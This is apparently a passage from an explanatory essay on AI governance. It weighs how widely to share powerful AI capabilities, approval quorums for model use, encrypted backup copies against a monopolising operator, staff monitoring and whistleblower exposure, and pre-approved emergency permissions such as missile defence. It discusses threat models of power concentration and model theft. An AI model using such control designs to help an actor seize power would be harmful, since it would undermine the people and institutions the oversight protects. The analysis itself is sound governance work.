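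Forethought replies that how widely to share access depends on the capability. It would share help with strategy and political analysis widely, since a single group could use this to gain power but the public could do little catastrophic harm with it. Tools for finding software flaws would go first to the people who defend important systems. Few people would have access to military research, and several government bodies would oversee it. In every case Forethought strongly advises against giving one actor sole access. Giving nobody access is safe only if nobody can get round the ban, because a single person who did would have a monopoly.

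Organisations can also share the use of a model without sharing its weights. Five of them could send requests to one protected copy, which would add accounts to guard but no new copies. However, whoever runs that copy could cut the others off, perhaps just when they most need it. To guard against this, a second organisation could keep an encrypted copy that works only if several independent key holders agree. That adds one copy to protect, which seems worthwhile if the main fear is a leader with a monopoly, but not if it is theft.

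### Who controls the gatekeepers?

The other objection is that closing all but one route to powerful AI gives great power to the people who control that route. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made this criticism of Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that the plan focuses heavily on controlling AI and not at all on controlling the officials who could shut it down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues support preparing for some of the same risks but want to avoid creating a regulator that someone could misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

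Dario Amodei told CBS in September that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company, according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He suggested that a group of democratic governments might oversee it together, and said this would take years. His November proposal would also make the government follow a defined process before blocking a model. If that process were strict enough to prevent all abuse of the veto, it could make the veto unusable. Calvin objected that a draft bill from Anthropic seemed to set such a high bar that the government could hardly block anything.

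Approvers who can only refuse requests have less power than someone who can use the model. They could still demand favours, or block a rival's requests while approving an ally's. Short terms, published reasons and a right of appeal would make this harder, as would a lower approval threshold. Any one approver can block a request under a 5-of-5 rule, but it takes three to block one under a 3-of-5 rule.

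Blocking every way round approval also requires close monitoring of staff, and records kept to catch thieves can expose whistleblowers too. If executives can see who opened which document, they can probably work out who spoke to a journalist. A company can reduce this risk by recording access to weights and powerful models but not private conversations, applying the same monitoring to executives, and letting an outside body keep the logs. Staff also need a way to contact that body that the company can't monitor. They would still work under more surveillance than in most offices, and some good researchers may refuse to work under those conditions.

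An approval rule can also block urgent action. If each approver independently has a 90% chance of being reachable within an hour, a 3-of-5 quorum is available 99% of the time, a 4-of-5 quorum 92% and a 5-of-5 quorum only 59%. For engineers, a sensible compromise was to let one person stop a model but not copy it. That works when stopping is the safe choice, but stopping a system that is intercepting missiles may not be safe. This is the strongest argument for the clause in NSPM-11.

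The approvers could agree in advance on what an AI system may do for a limited time in a particular emergency, so that nobody has to reach them during an attack. For a missile defence system, they might approve firing at incoming missiles for 24 hours. Any wider use, or a second day, would need a new vote. A leader could still invent the emergency, but the permission would cover only missile defence, which is of little use for seizing power.
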